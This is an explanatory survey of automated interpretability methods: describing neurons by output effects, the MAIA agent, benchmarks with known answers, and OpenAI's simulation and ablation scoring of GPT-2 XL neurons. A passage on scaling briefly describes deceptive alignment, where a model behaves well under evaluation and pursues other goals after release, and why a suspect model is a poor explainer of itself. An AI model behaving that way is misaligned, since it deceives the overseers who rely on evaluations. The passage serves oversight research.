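All of these methods describe the text that makes a neuron fire. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh et al., 2025) instead bases descriptions on how a unit affects the model's predictions, and proposes two ways to determine that effect.

One method multiplies the neuron's output weights by the table that turns the final list into next-token predictions. This gives a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the neuron directly promotes the tokens with the highest scores. The method takes little compute because it needs no text, but it ignores anything that later layers do with the neuron's output. The other method accounts for those layers by increasing the neuron's activation and recording which tokens become more likely. In both cases, a language model turns the resulting list of tokens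 into a description.

The two kinds of description can differ completely, as they would for the six Llama neurons that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". Someone who wants to change a model's behaviour by turning a unit up or down needs the description based on output.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested how well descriptions identified the text that activates a unit and how well they captured the unit's effect on output. Combining both new methods with the usual one, which is based on top-activating text, gave the best results on both tests. The output-based descriptions were often more abstract versions of the input-based ones, and sometimes the two together suggested a meaning that neither had alone.

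### Letting the explainer run experiments

OpenAI's revision procedure followed a fixed sequence, but an agent can choose each experiment based on earlier results. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduces such an agent, called MAIA, for studying models that process images. MAIA uses GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to choose the experiments and write short Python programs that run them on a neuron.

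MAIA often starts by retrieving the 15 images in a standard collection that activate the neuron most. It can then generate new images from a written description or edit existing ones. If a neuron fires on a picture of a pet in a bow tie, for instance, MAIA can create a picture of a child in a bow tie to find out whether the pet matters. It can also add antelope horns to a horse, a combination unlikely to appear in a collection of real photographs. These experiments change one thing at a time, so they can separate causes that usually appear together.

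The researchers ran MAIA on 100 neurons or similar units from each of three image models. Its descriptions predicted activations on new images better than descriptions from MILAN, the earlier system trained on human annotations. But MAIA needed human guidance, because it tended to look for evidence that supported its first hypothesis and to draw conclusions from too few images. To reduce the first problem, the researchers let MAIA get image descriptions from a separate instance of GPT-4V that had no access to the earlier experiments.

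*Beyond Top Activations* reports that MAIA cost about $65 per 100 neurons on one image model and $116 on another, even with a cheaper version of GPT-4. At those prices, explaining GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons would cost about $200,000 to $356,000. MAIA also produced no description for about 10 of the 100 neurons in the first model and 20 of the 100 in the second until the team ran it again.

A simpler loop, with fewer tools than MAIA's, may be enough. In *LINE* (2026), a language model as small as Llama 3.1 8B proposes a concept, an image generator makes pictures of it, and the neuron's responses guide the next proposal. The system records every concept it has tried, which helps reveal neurons that respond to several unrelated things. It matched or beat earlier methods at labelling neurons. The loop is even simpler for a text model, because the explainer can write the test sentences itself.

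### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of a real neuron in advance, so a poor result could mean that the explainer failed or that no short explanation exists. Researchers can rule out the second possibility by testing the explainer on invented neurons that do have a short explanation.

OpenAI created 19 "neuron puzzles", handmade patterns of activation with a known meaning. Lee and colleagues used them to compare prompts. They measured how similar each explanation was to the correct one, using software that converts sentences into lists of numbers. With GPT-4, the average similarity was 0.856 for the original prompt and 0.866 for Summary. With only 19 puzzles, the difference is borderline statistically significant.

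The similarity score can help rank prompts, but it cannot show how many puzzles an explainer solved, so an average of 0.866 doesn't mean that 87% of the answers were right. On the same scale, GPT-3.5's explanations of random GPT-2 XL neurons scored between 0.82 and 0.85 for similarity to OpenAI's, although most of OpenAI's explanations were poor.

A test of SASC gives a clearer answer. Atkinson and Feucht describe this method, which summarises the short phrases that activate a unit most. Its developers built artificial units that respond to known topics, such as mathematics or sarcasm. SASC identified the right topic for 88% of them, but for only about 67% when they restricted the available text or added a lot of noise. These figures may be too high, because the text that SASC searched came from the same dataset as the topics.

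The FIND benchmark, which Schwettmann and colleagues introduced in 2023, tests explainers that run experiments. It contains artificial functions that operate on numbers, text or concepts, each with a known description. The explainer cannot see how a function works, but it can choose inputs and observe the outputs. Some functions follow one rule but behave differently for a small range of inputs. Language models could often work out the general rule but missed these local exceptions. Similarly, OpenAI's explanations often named the right subject but defined it too broadly.

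Shaham and colleagues built a similar test for MAIA using artificial neurons. Each neuron's activation was an image-recognition model's estimate of the probability that a chosen concept was in the picture. Human judges clearly preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's. These neurons were probably much easier to describe than most real ones, since each had been built from a short written description.

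## Scoring an explanation by simulating the neuron

Real neurons have no known correct explanations to compare against, but OpenAI could record their exact activations on any text. Its scoring method uses those activations instead of a human grade. A good explanation should let a reader who has never seen the neuron predict its activations. A person could make the predictions, but OpenAI used GPT-4 so that it could score every neuron.

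The simulator has to give a number for every token, including those on which the neuron is inactive, whereas a rater may see only the strongest examples. Labels that are too broad can therefore lower the score, as can labels that are too narrow. The simulator also has to give a number for borderline cases, such as "weekend" for the label "days of the week".

The score depends on the simulator as well as the explanation. Chen scored GPT-4's explanations of 400 GPT-2 XL neurons on the same texts with different simulators. The average score was 0.160 with GPT-4, 0.125 with the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and 0.197 with Jev, a commercial model that picks from a fixed set of answers instead of writing text. The gap between GPT-4 and Llama could be due to chance, but Jev's lead over GPT-4 was statistically significant. The explanations mattered far more than the simulator. When Chen gave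 Jev explanations of other neurons, its average score fell to 0.017.

OpenAI used GPT-4 as both explainer and simulator. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* argues against using the same model for both, because it may misunderstand a concept the same way in each role, or write explanations in a kind of code that only it can read. Either would raise the score without helping a human reader. OpenAI did find that people tended to prefer the higher-scoring explanations.

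### How the simulator makes a prediction

The simulator's prompt is laid out much like the explainer's, except that each worked example gives the explanation first and the activations after it. The instructions include a reminder that most activations will be 0. Last come the new neuron's explanation and a new text, with the word "unknown" in place of every activation. Here is a simplified, made-up version of that last part:

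```
This neuron activates on days of the week

We           unknown
leave        unknown
on           unknown
Thursday     unknown
after        unknown
lunch        unknown
```

A language model calculates next-token probabilities at every position, even where the prompt already contains the next token. In this prompt, "unknown" follows "Thursday", but OpenAI's method ignores it and looks up the probabilities that GPT-4 gave to the numbers from 0 to 10 as the next token.

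Suppose GPT-4 gave "unknown" a probability of 60%. It gave 4% to the number 0, 8% to 7, 12% to 8, 8% to 9 and 8% to 10. The numbers add up to 40%, so dividing each by 0.4 makes them add up to 100%. The prediction is the expected value, which is the average of the numbers weighted by their probabilities:

*s* = Σ *k* · *P*(*k*) = 0 × 0.10 + 7 × 0.20 + 8 × 0.30 + 9 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.20 = 7.6

GPT-4 gives the numbers a reasonable probability because OpenAI's worked examples show "unknown" for the first tokens of a text and then switch to real activations. A number could therefore plausibly come next at any point.

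The expected value keeps information that the most likely number alone would lose. For "weekend", the simulator might give a 60% probability to 0 and 40% to 5. The most likely number is 0, the same as for "lunch", but the expected value is 2. Because most activations are 0, the most likely number could easily be 0 throughout an entire text.

GPT-4 uses only the text up to a token to make its prediction for that token. This restriction is fair because GPT-2 XL also processes text from left to right, so its neurons cannot respond to later words. The restriction also probably matters little. Jev normally receives the whole text, and when Chen withheld the later tokens, Jev's average score on 100 neurons changed only from 0.185 to 0.182.

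### Getting every prediction in one pass

This method gets the predictions for a whole text in a single pass, in which the simulator reads the prompt once without generating any tokens. The simplest alternative is to use a separate prompt for each token. Scoring GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons on ten 64-token excerpts each takes about 3.1 million passes with the single-pass method, but would take about 197 million with separate prompts.

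The simulator could also copy out the text and write a number beside each token. That needs only one prompt per excerpt, but the simulator would have to generate about 256 tokens one after another, and a copying mistake could ruin the predictions for the whole excerpt. Each number would also depend on the numbers before it, so one bad guess could lead to others. The single-pass method prevents this by marking every earlier activation as "unknown".

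Chen rebuilt the single-pass method with Llama and ran it on 11,590 texts in 2 hours and 10 minutes, using one Nvidia H200 data-centre chip. At that speed, 3.1 million excerpts would take about 24 days. A better program could be much faster, because the chip averaged only 4.6% of its capacity while the software sorted through the probabilities.

The method fails if the software's list of most likely tokens includes none of the numbers. Chen first requested the top 20 tokens at each position, and 21 of 100 trial texts had at least one position without a number. With the top 100 tokens, only 88 of the 11,590 texts failed.

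The single-pass method also requires the simulator's token probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Lee and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct as the simulator because OpenAI's public interface did not return GPT-4's token probabilities. van der Ben and colleagues avoided the problem by having Gemini Flash write a list of numbers between 0 and 10. They describe these as predictions for individual tokens, but the wording of their prompt calls for one number per text. One number per text can show whether an explanation identifies the right texts, but not the right tokens within them.

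Even in a single pass, the simulator has to process each text again for every new explanation. *Linear Explanations* avoided this for images by using SigLIP as its simulator. SigLIP processes images and phrases separately, so each image only had to be processed once and the result could be reused for every explanation. This let the paper score each explanation on 10,000 images, compared with the five to ten excerpts OpenAI used. For text, detection and fuzzing take less compute because they replace the token-by-token numbers with yes-or-no questions.

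### Calculating the correlation

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the real and predicted activations, calculated over all the tokens in all the scoring texts together:

*r* = Σ (*aₜ* − *ā*)(*sₜ* − *s̄*) / √[Σ (*aₜ* − *ā*)² × Σ (*sₜ* − *s̄*)²]

Here *aₜ* is the real activation on token *t*, *sₜ* is the prediction, and *ā* and *s̄* are their averages over all the tokens. Take a text of eight tokens:

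| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Prediction | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

The averages are 2.25 and 3.25. The top of the fraction is 121.5, and the two sums of squares at the bottom are 123.5 and 151.5. The score is therefore 121.5 / √(123.5 × 151.5), or about 0.89. It is below 1 mainly because the simulator wrongly predicted firing on token 5.

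Doubling every prediction, to 0, 0, 20, 0, 12, 0, 20, 0, leaves the score at 0.89, as does adding 3 to every prediction. In general, multiplying the predictions by any positive number or adding any constant doesn't change the score. This is useful because the simulator has no information about whether a neuron peaks at 0.8 or at 8.

The score also cannot detect errors in the overall strength of the predictions. If a neuron fires on only one token, a simulator that predicts 0.02 there and 0 everywhere else gets a perfect score. A simulator that predicts 10 there and 9 everywhere else also gets a perfect score, although those numbers suggest a neuron that is almost always active. Anyone who wants to use the predictions to decide whether a neuron fires has to choose a cutoff separately.

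The score also doesn't show what kind of mistake the simulator made. It would have been 0.74 if the simulator had predicted 10 instead of 6 on token 5, and 0.75 if it had predicted 0 on both token 3 and token 5, avoiding the false alarm but missing a real activation.

The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in the real activations that the predictions can account for after the best rescaling. A score of 0.8 corresponds to 64%, and GPT-4's average of 0.16 on Chen's 400 neurons corresponds to less than 3%. Bills and colleagues say that explanations scoring at least 0.8 account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior".

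*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) applied OpenAI's scoring to SAE features. The label "instances of the letter 'W' and words beginning with 'w'" scored 0.55, "legal terms and court case references" scored 0.19, and "actions performed by a subject or object" scored −0.11. A negative score means the predicted activations tended to be higher where the real ones were lower.

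Calculating one correlation over all the texts is different from averaging a separate correlation for each. It has the advantage of including texts on which the neuron never fires, which often have no variation to correlate with. But it combines two abilities: picking out the texts that activate the neuron, and picking out the right tokens within them. Chen separates the two:

*r* = *r*w √(1 − *η*²) √(1 − *η̂*²) + *r*b *η η̂*

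*r*w is the correlation between activations and predictions after subtracting each text's average from both. *r*b is the correlation between the texts' average activations and their average predictions. *η*² is the share of the variation in real activations that lies between texts, and *η̂*² is the same share for the predictions. Chen applied the formula to Jev's scores for 49 SAE features. The average score was 0.331, of which 0.285 came from differences within texts and 0.045 from differences between them, so Jev was mostly finding the right tokens. In other cases, differences between texts can contribute more than differences within them, depending on which texts the researchers choose.

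### Choosing the scoring texts

OpenAI reported two versions of the score. The random-only version uses random excerpts, while the top-and-random version uses a mix of random excerpts and some that activate the neuron most strongly. OpenAI's published data for GPT-2 XL has ten excerpts per neuron, with the five strongest listed first.

Researchers learn little from random text about a neuron that seldom fires, although such text is the natural choice for testing how well an explanation works in ordinary use. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the example of a feature that activates only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, which make up about 0.01% of tokens. If the mentions were spread evenly through the training data, about 94% of random sets of ten excerpts would contain none. The feature's activation would then be zero throughout, so the correlation would be undefined and researchers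 would learn nothing about the explanation.

The problem is harder to notice with GPT-2 neurons because a quiet neuron's activation still varies slightly, often just below zero. The formula will produce a score from these small variations, although the explanation was never meant to describe them. If a neuron activates on 0.01% of tokens, researchers would need 100,000 tokens, or about 1,560 excerpts, per neuron to expect even ten real activations.

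Adding the strongest excerpts guarantees that the neuron fires somewhere in the set. Atkinson and Feucht give a second reason for including them. A polysemantic neuron may have no accurate short explanation, but researchers might still want to know whether the method would work if they solved polysemanticity. The strongest excerpts are more likely to share a single meaning, so including them comes closer to testing this.

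Top-and-random scores make explanations look better than they are. EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, describes a feature that activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The explanation "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but it can still get a high top-and-random score. Suppose the feature always activates with the same strength, one token in 10,000 activates it, and another four in 10,000 are "stop" in other contexts. Over a very large body of text, only a fifth of the predicted activations would be real, and the score would be about 0.45.

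Suppose that a top-and-random set has five random excerpts and five strong excerpts, each strong one containing exactly one "stop", which activates the feature. There is an 88% chance that the random excerpts contain no "stop" that fails to activate the feature, in which case the explanation gets a perfect score. One such "stop" would lower the score only to 0.91. The set is too small to include many of the cases that would expose the mistake.

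Oikarinen and colleagues exposed this weakness when they tested overly broad labels, which should lower the score. Ordinary correlation fell at least 99% of the time in all six settings with detailed results. Correlation on top-and-random sets fell only 48% to 51% of the time in four of those settings, no better than chance, and 93% and 94% of the time in the other two.

Top-and-random scores can also change which method looks best. The forum post *Explainer—AutoInterpretation Finds Sparse Coding Beats Alternatives* describes an earlier stage of Cunningham's work. His learned features beat all the alternatives on both the strongest texts and the random ones when each group was scored separately, but not when a single score covered both. Activations in the part of the model he was studying could stay high throughout a text. GPT-4's explanations were good enough to distinguish those texts from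 random ones, but not to explain the differences between tokens within them. Chen later showed that even rules that ignore the explanation can exploit the difference between strong and random texts.

The inputs that activate a neuron most strongly may also be a poor guide to what it contributes to the model. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* tested this on ResNet-50, an image-recognition model, by setting one neuron at a time to zero and measuring how the model's predictions changed. On average, the 0.2% of images that activated a neuron most accounted for only about 1.5% of its total effect, and the top 10% accounted for 31%. One neuron responded most strongly to snow and skiing, but also, more weakly, to dogs.

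Random-only scoring is workable with enough inputs. The same study used it for its 10,000-image tests, where even fairly rare concepts appear several times. OpenAI could not feasibly run anywhere near that many GPT-4 simulations per neuron, so its top-and-random scores are best read as a measure of how well an explanation describes a neuron's strongest activity.

### Measuring the effect on the model's output

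Correlation gives equal weight to equal errors, whether or not they matter to GPT-2 XL. OpenAI also developed an ablation score, which measures how much the model's output changes when simulated activations replace the neuron's real ones. Atkinson and Feucht call it the gold standard. The formula is:

ablation score = 1 − E*ₓ*[AvgJSD(*m*(*x*, *n* = *s*(*x*)) ‖ *m*(*x*))] / E*ₓ*[AvgJSD(*m*(*x*, *n* = *μ*) ‖ *m*(*x*))]

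- *m*(*x*) is the set of next-token probabilities that the unmodified model produces at each position in text *x*.
- *m*(*x*, *n* = *s*(*x*)) is the same set after the simulator's predictions replace the activations of neuron *n*.
- *m*(*x*, *n* = *μ*) is the same set after the neuron's average activation over all tokens, *μ*, replaces its activation everywhere.
- AvgJSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, averaged over the positions in the text.
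- E*ₓ* is the average over all the texts.

To calculate the divergence between two sets of probabilities *P* and *Q*, one first takes their midpoint, *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2. Then:

JSD(*P* ‖ *Q*) = ½ Σ *Pᵢ* ln(*Pᵢ*/*Mᵢ*) + ½ Σ *Qᵢ* ln(*Qᵢ*/*Mᵢ*)

The result is zero if *P* and *Q* are identical. An ablation score of 1 therefore means that the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged. A score of 0 means that they change the output as much as the constant average does, which requires no explanation of the neuron. A negative score means that they change it more.

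For example, suppose the unmodified model gives "morning" a 40% chance of coming next. Fixing the neuron at its average activation changes the chance to 30%, and using the simulated activation changes it to 38%. If all other words count as a single alternative, the divergences from the unmodified model are about 0.0055 for the average and 0.00021 for the simulation. The score at this position is 1 − 0.00021/0.0055, or about 0.96. The simulation changes the probability by a fifth as much as the average does (2 percentage points instead of 10), but its divergence is only about a twenty-fifth as large, because divergence grows roughly with the square of the error.

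Unlike correlation, ablation requires predictions of the right size, so the researchers have to convert the simulator's 0-to-10 scale into real activations by multiplying each prediction by one number and adding another. OpenAI calculated both numbers from the correlation between predicted and real activations. In the eight-token example, the standard least-squares method turns a prediction of 10 into 7.7 and a prediction of 6 into 4.5. When the correlation is weak, the method moves all the predictions close to the neuron's average, so the ablation score is near 0. *Linear Explanations* instead searched for the two numbers that gave the best ablation score on separate data, which produced noticeably higher scores but required more computation.

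According to Atkinson and Feucht, OpenAI found correlation to be a reasonable substitute for the ablation score. The image study supports this. Its version of the ablation score measured changes in the model's loss instead of the Jensen-Shannon divergence. These are the averages for five ways of labelling neurons in the same layer of ResNet-50, the last two being versions of the study's own method:

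| Labelling method | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.022 |
| Linear explanations from existing labels | 0.292 | 0.043 |
| Linear explanations from SigLIP's labels | 0.377 | 0.073 |

Both measures rank the five methods in the same order, and the researchers found a clear quadratic relationship between the two. This is roughly what one would expect if damage to the output grows with the square of the error. After the best rescaling, predictions with a correlation of *r* leave 1 − *r*² of the variation unexplained, so the ablation score should be about *r*². Where the correlations are highest, the ablation scores in the table are only about half that, probably because the study used absolute changes in loss, which don't shrink as quickly when errors get smaller.

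Correlation predicts well which explanations will have higher ablation scores, but those scores are much lower than the correlations would suggest. Explanations with an average correlation of 0.377 recovered only about 7% of the neurons' effect on the output. Most of OpenAI's explanations had ablation scores very close to 0 on random text.

The ablation score can be unreliable when other neurons can make up for the one being tested. For any one of the six Llama neurons that work together after "an", both divergences in the formula would be tiny, so small accidental differences could change the score a lot.

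OpenAI mostly used correlation because ablation requires many more runs of the model. One ordinary run of GPT-2 XL over an excerpt records the activations of all 307,200 neurons, and correlation requires no other data from the model. The ablation score would require two more runs for each neuron and excerpt, one with the simulated activations and one with the average. With ten excerpts per neuron, that would add about 6.1 million runs to the GPT-4 simulations that both scores require.

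## What the run over every GPT-2 XL neuron found

Most of the 307,200 explanations scored poorly. Pichat, Campoli and colleagues (2024), in *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI*, put the average score at about 0.15. OpenAI counted over 1,000 neurons with scores of at least 0.8. Huang and colleagues later audited this top group and counted about 1,700, or roughly 0.6% of the total. All these scores date from 2023, when GPT-4 was new.

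The high scorers barely affect the average of 0.15. If 1,700 neurons averaged 0.85, they would contribute less than 0.005 to it. Nearly all the rest comes from explanations that were loosely related to what their neurons did.

Even 0.15 is generous, because it is almost certainly a top-and-random score. The 400 neurons that Chen sampled from the published data averaged 0.160 on top-and-random sets. Atkinson and Feucht describe the results on random text as "quite low" and the top-and-random results as more encouraging.

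GPT-4 saw five excerpts per neuron. Pichat and colleagues report that showing it more did not raise the scores much, and that including weaker activations lowered them. The second result is hard to interpret because half of each scoring set also came from the top of the neuron's range. Such a test favors an explanation based on the strongest excerpts, even if one based on the whole range would describe the neuron better.

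### Early layers, late layers and a simple table

Explanations generally scored lower for neurons in later layers than for those in earlier ones. The decline was probably not steady. Layer 10 is in the first quarter of the model, so with a steady decline its neurons should have scored above average, but they averaged 0.147, about the same as the model as a whole.

The OpenAI team also compared GPT-4's explanations with a much simpler way of predicting activations. For each neuron, they made a table of its average activation on every token in the vocabulary. They then predicted its activation on new text by looking up each token, ignoring the words around it. In a third method, GPT-4 wrote an explanation from the tokens with the highest averages in the table.

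In the early layers, the table scored higher than GPT-4's explanations. This implies that many early neurons respond mainly to the current token, whatever its context. It also suggests why GPT-4 had trouble with neurons that seem easy to explain. A neuron may fire on dozens of unrelated fragments, such as "mag" and "ork", which a table can store but a short phrase can't describe.

Later neurons depend more on context. *Neuron to Graph* (2023) tested two kinds of table on each layer of another language model. A table of the highest activation seen for each token missed more of the real activations in later layers, while a table that also stored a few tokens of preceding context caught more of them. The paper attributes this to later neurons, which tend to need longer and more specific contexts. Neither table relies on a language model to write or simulate anything, so at least part of the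 depth trend must come from the neurons themselves and not from GPT-4's shortcomings.

The table is a useful baseline but a poor explanation. A full set of tables for GPT-2 XL would have 50,257 × 307,200 entries, or about 15.4 billion, which is ten times the model's parameter count.

The table also fails on any neuron that responds to a word only in certain contexts. Suppose a neuron fires only on "had" in hypothetical sentences ("if she had known"), always with the same strength, and that one in ten uses of "had" is hypothetical. The table would predict weak firing on every "had" and, over a large body of text, would score about √0.1, or 0.32. The explanation "'had' in hypothetical statements" could score close to 1 with a good enough simulator.

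This makes the table a good way to find neurons that do more than recognise tokens. Bills and colleagues credit their teammate Dan Mossing with finding many of the less trivial neurons by comparing them with token baselines. These included neurons for similes, which respond to "like" in "ran like a deer" but not in "I like deer".

### What happens when the models get bigger

The team varied the size of the explainer, the simulator and the subject model in separate experiments.

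Explanations improved slowly as the explainer model got larger. Some of this gain may have come from larger models handling OpenAI's complicated prompt better, since GPT-4 lost its lead over GPT-3.5 when Lee and colleagues used a plain list of tokens. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* later found that the gains from larger explainers tend to level off.

Larger simulators also did better, but even the best fell short of human performance in human evaluations. Some of the low scores are therefore partly due to the simulator. It probably doesn't explain most of the problem, though, because even the best simulator in Chen's later comparison raised the average only slightly.

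With larger subject models, the scores fell sharply. Atkinson and Feucht write that they "plummet".

This is the most important of the three trends for explaining frontier models, the most capable models of the day. OpenAI was counting on better models to write better explanations, but the models that need explaining grow too. In these experiments, making the explained model larger lowered the quality of explanations more than using a better explainer raised it. If both trends continued, explanations of each new generation of models would get worse, even with the newest model as the explainer.

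The 2023 run also had the advantage of using a much larger model to explain a smaller one. According to Atkinson and Feucht, GPT-4 is thought to have about 1.75 trillion parameters, over 1,100 times as many as GPT-2 XL. This advantage would be impossible with a frontier model, because there would be no much larger model to explain it.

Safety concerns could make the mismatch worse. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain how AI works* quotes the team as hoping to detect deceptive alignment, in which a model behaves well during evaluation but would pursue other goals after release. A model suspected of this is a poor choice to explain itself or closely related models, so OpenAI hoped to use smaller models that people could trust. A small model would then be explaining a large one, the reverse of the setup that produced an average of 0.15.

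OpenAI suggested that the method may work poorly on larger models because later layers are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers. For example, the smallest GPT-2 has 12 and GPT-2 XL has 48. If depth were the only reason, the early layers of a large model would be about as easy to explain as those of a small one, and a partial explanation of a frontier model might still be possible. If neurons in large models are also more specialised or have more meanings at every depth, even a partial explanation would be harder.

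Neurons in later layers may be harder to explain mainly because the explanations describe them in terms of the original text. A description of a neuron in layer 40 has to summarise everything the 39 earlier layers did to that text. Describing the neuron in terms of neurons in the layers just before it might be much simpler, but would help only someone who already understood those neurons. OpenAI said that a long-term goal was to explain whole circuits, which are groups of neurons and attention heads that work together.

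### Searching for directions that are easier to explain

Since many neurons have several meanings, the team also looked for mixtures of neurons that GPT-4 could explain better. A direction in a layer is a list of 6,400 weights, one for each neuron. Its activation on token *t* is the weighted sum of the neurons' activations:

*a*(*t*) = *d* · *hₜ*

Here *d* is the list of weights and *hₜ* is the list of the 6,400 activations on that token. A single neuron is the case where one weight is 1 and the others are 0.

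The search starts with a random direction and repeats two steps:

1. GPT-4 explains the direction and simulates it from the explanation, just as it would for a neuron.
2. The program holds the simulated activations fixed and adjusts the weights to raise the correlation between the direction's real activations and the simulated ones.

Holding the simulation fixed is what makes the second step practical. Nobody can easily calculate how GPT-4's explanation would change if one of the weights changed slightly. With the simulated activations fixed, the score depends on the weights through an ordinary formula, and calculus gives the change that raises it fastest:

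∇*r* = (1/*Nσ*) Σ (*ŝₜ* − *r âₜ*)(*hₜ* − *h̄*)

*ŝₜ* and *âₜ* are the simulated and real activations on token *t*, each rescaled to average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. *N* is the number of tokens, *r* is the current correlation, *σ* is the standard deviation of the direction's activations before rescaling, and *h̄* is the average of the lists *hₜ*. The formula raises the weights of neurons that fire on tokens where the simulator predicted more activity than the direction shows, and lowers the weights of neurons that fire where it predicted less.

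Suppose GPT-4 labels a direction "days of the week", but the direction also fires on "Philadelphia". The adjustment would give more weight to neurons that fire on day names and less to those that fire on "Philadelphia". The new direction would fit the label better, and GPT-4 would then write a new explanation for it.

In layer 10, the directions had an average top-and-random score of 0.718, which is higher than the scores of about 98.5% of neurons. The layer's neurons averaged 0.147. This shows that GPT-4 could explain and simulate well when given a suitable unit, so its own limits cannot be the main reason the average neuron scored so low.

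The search adjusts each direction to raise the same score that is then used to judge it. Each direction has 6,400 adjustable weights, while ten excerpts of 64 tokens contain only 640 tokens, so a direction can match almost any set of predictions on them. A high score is therefore informative only on text that the search did not use, and without such a test it does not show that the neuron is the wrong unit to explain.

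Good results on new text would show that one can read something like "days of the week" from layer 10 by taking a weighted sum, which is plausible for many properties of text. They would not show whether GPT-2 XL uses that sum, which would take something like the ablation score to test.

The comparison is also uneven. The 0.147 is an average over neurons regardless of how easy they are to explain, while the search could select the directions that were easiest for GPT-4 to describe. The 6,400 neurons together contain all of the layer's activity, but a set of high-scoring directions could overlap heavily and leave most of it out.

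Sparse autoencoders offer a better test of whether some units are easier to explain than neurons, because their training doesn't use explanations or scores. On MLP activations, the features in *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* scored higher than both neurons and random directions under OpenAI's method. This result is stronger evidence than the 0.718 score because it can't come from fitting the score.

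One of the post's examples shows that a low score can also come from a poor explanation of an interpretable feature. GPT-4 described a feature as "the dollar sign symbol", and the explanation scored 0.38. On 14 tokens of text listing prices in three currencies, the feature had activations of 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€" and 4.9 on "$", and 0 on everything else. On those tokens, a simulator that predicted activity only on the dollar sign would score 0.55, while one that predicted equal activity on all three symbols would score 0.98.

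On balance, the search shows that short English phrases describe GPT-2 XL's neurons poorly, but this doesn't mean neurons are the wrong units for understanding how the model works. The neurons that Arora and colleagues picked out can account for how a model matches verbs to subjects, whether or not anyone can describe each one in a phrase.

### Changing the model instead

Training a model differently from the start can also make its units easier to explain. The team trained models with different activation functions, the fixed curve that each neuron applies to its input, and found that this improved explanation scores. One was a sparse activation function, suggested by Gabriel Goh, in which few neurons are active at a time. Pichat and colleagues also list sparsity among the things that raised scores.

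This is probably because an explanation has fewer cases to cover when a neuron fires less often. But training may also move some of the model's information into weak activations or combinations of neurons, where OpenAI's scoring would largely miss it. Bricken and colleagues also tried sparsity alone, and it did not give each neuron a single meaning.

Higher scores from a new activation function are therefore encouraging, but they don't prove that the neurons are simpler. The approach also doesn't help with an existing model, because it requires training a new one and accepting any loss in performance.

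### Neurons that interested the researchers

OpenAI found that most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting". It also found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 could not explain well. Neurons that respond to an obvious word or topic get high scores most easily, so sorting by score puts the dull ones first.

Steven Bills found a neuron that responds when a pattern breaks. In the sequence 1, 2, 3, 5, the "5" is unusual only because a reader expects a 4. No list of tokens could describe this neuron, because a "5" fits after 1, 2, 3, 4. To explain the neuron, GPT-4 would have to identify that excerpts on different subjects all contain an interrupted sequence.

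Another neuron fires when the next token is likely to be "from". It could fire on "derived", "prevented" and "suffers", which have little in common except that "from" tends to follow them. An explainer that looks for a shared meaning in the active tokens will probably miss this pattern. Mossing also experimented with explanations based on the next token, which suit such neurons better.

A third neuron responds to "together" only when it follows "get", so the label "the word 'together'" would be too broad. Leo Gao found a similarly specific neuron, which the team called the "don't stop" neuron.

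### What OpenAI released

OpenAI published its explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, along with its code and a website for browsing them. For each neuron, the data include the scoring excerpts, the real activations and GPT-4's prediction for every token, so others can check the scores without running GPT-4 again. Chen recalculated the scores of 400 neurons from the stored predictions, and all of them matched the published values.

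The release also has excerpts from several parts of each neuron's activation range, as well as random ones, so users can test a label on more than the strongest examples. Other files list each neuron's tokens with the highest average activations and the neurons in other layers with the strongest connections to it. Connection strength is the sum of the products of one neuron's output weights and a later neuron's input weights, adjusted for how the model rescales numbers between layers. It leaves out any effect that one neuron has on the other through the layers between them.

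Pichat and colleagues used the activation data to study all 12,800 neurons in the first two layers. For each neuron, they took the 100 tokens with the highest average activations, ordered them by activation and measured how similar neighbouring tokens were in meaning. Their measure was cosine similarity, which compares the lists of numbers that GPT-2 XL uses to represent the tokens and gives 1 for lists that point in the same direction. The average similarity was 0.38 in the first layer and 0.42 in the second. Among the most strongly activating tokens, it rose to at most 0.48 in the first layer and 0.55 in the second.

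Token similarity tended to increase with activation for about three-quarters of the neurons in the first layer and four-fifths in the second. The effect was weak, with average rank correlations of 0.10 and 0.13, and it was statistically significant for only a minority of neurons. Still, even in these two layers, a neuron's top few tokens tend to look more alike than the rest of its top 100. An explainer that reads only the strongest excerpts will therefore tend to make the neuron seem more uniform than it is.

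## Testing high-scoring explanations against meaning and cause

OpenAI counted a GPT-2 XL neuron as well explained if its explanation scored at least 0.8, and each score came from just ten excerpts. Huang and colleagues applied two harder tests to these explanations. They checked whether a neuron fires on what its explanation describes and on nothing else, and whether the neurons affect the model's behaviour in the way their explanations suggest.

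### Does the neuron fire on what the phrase describes?

The researchers randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 neurons with scores of 0.8 or more. They treated each explanation as a set of strings. For example, the set for "years between 2000 and 2003" includes "2000", "2001", "2002" and "2003", as well as "the year before 2002" and endless other ways of naming those years, so any test can only sample the set.

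The researchers collected two groups of sentences for each neuron. For the first, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence around each. If many of these sentences don't activate the neuron, the explanation is too broad. For the second, the researchers searched a large body of text for strings that activate the neuron, and GPT-3.5 classified each one by whether it fit the explanation. Strings that don't fit show what the explanation leaves out. The researchers checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

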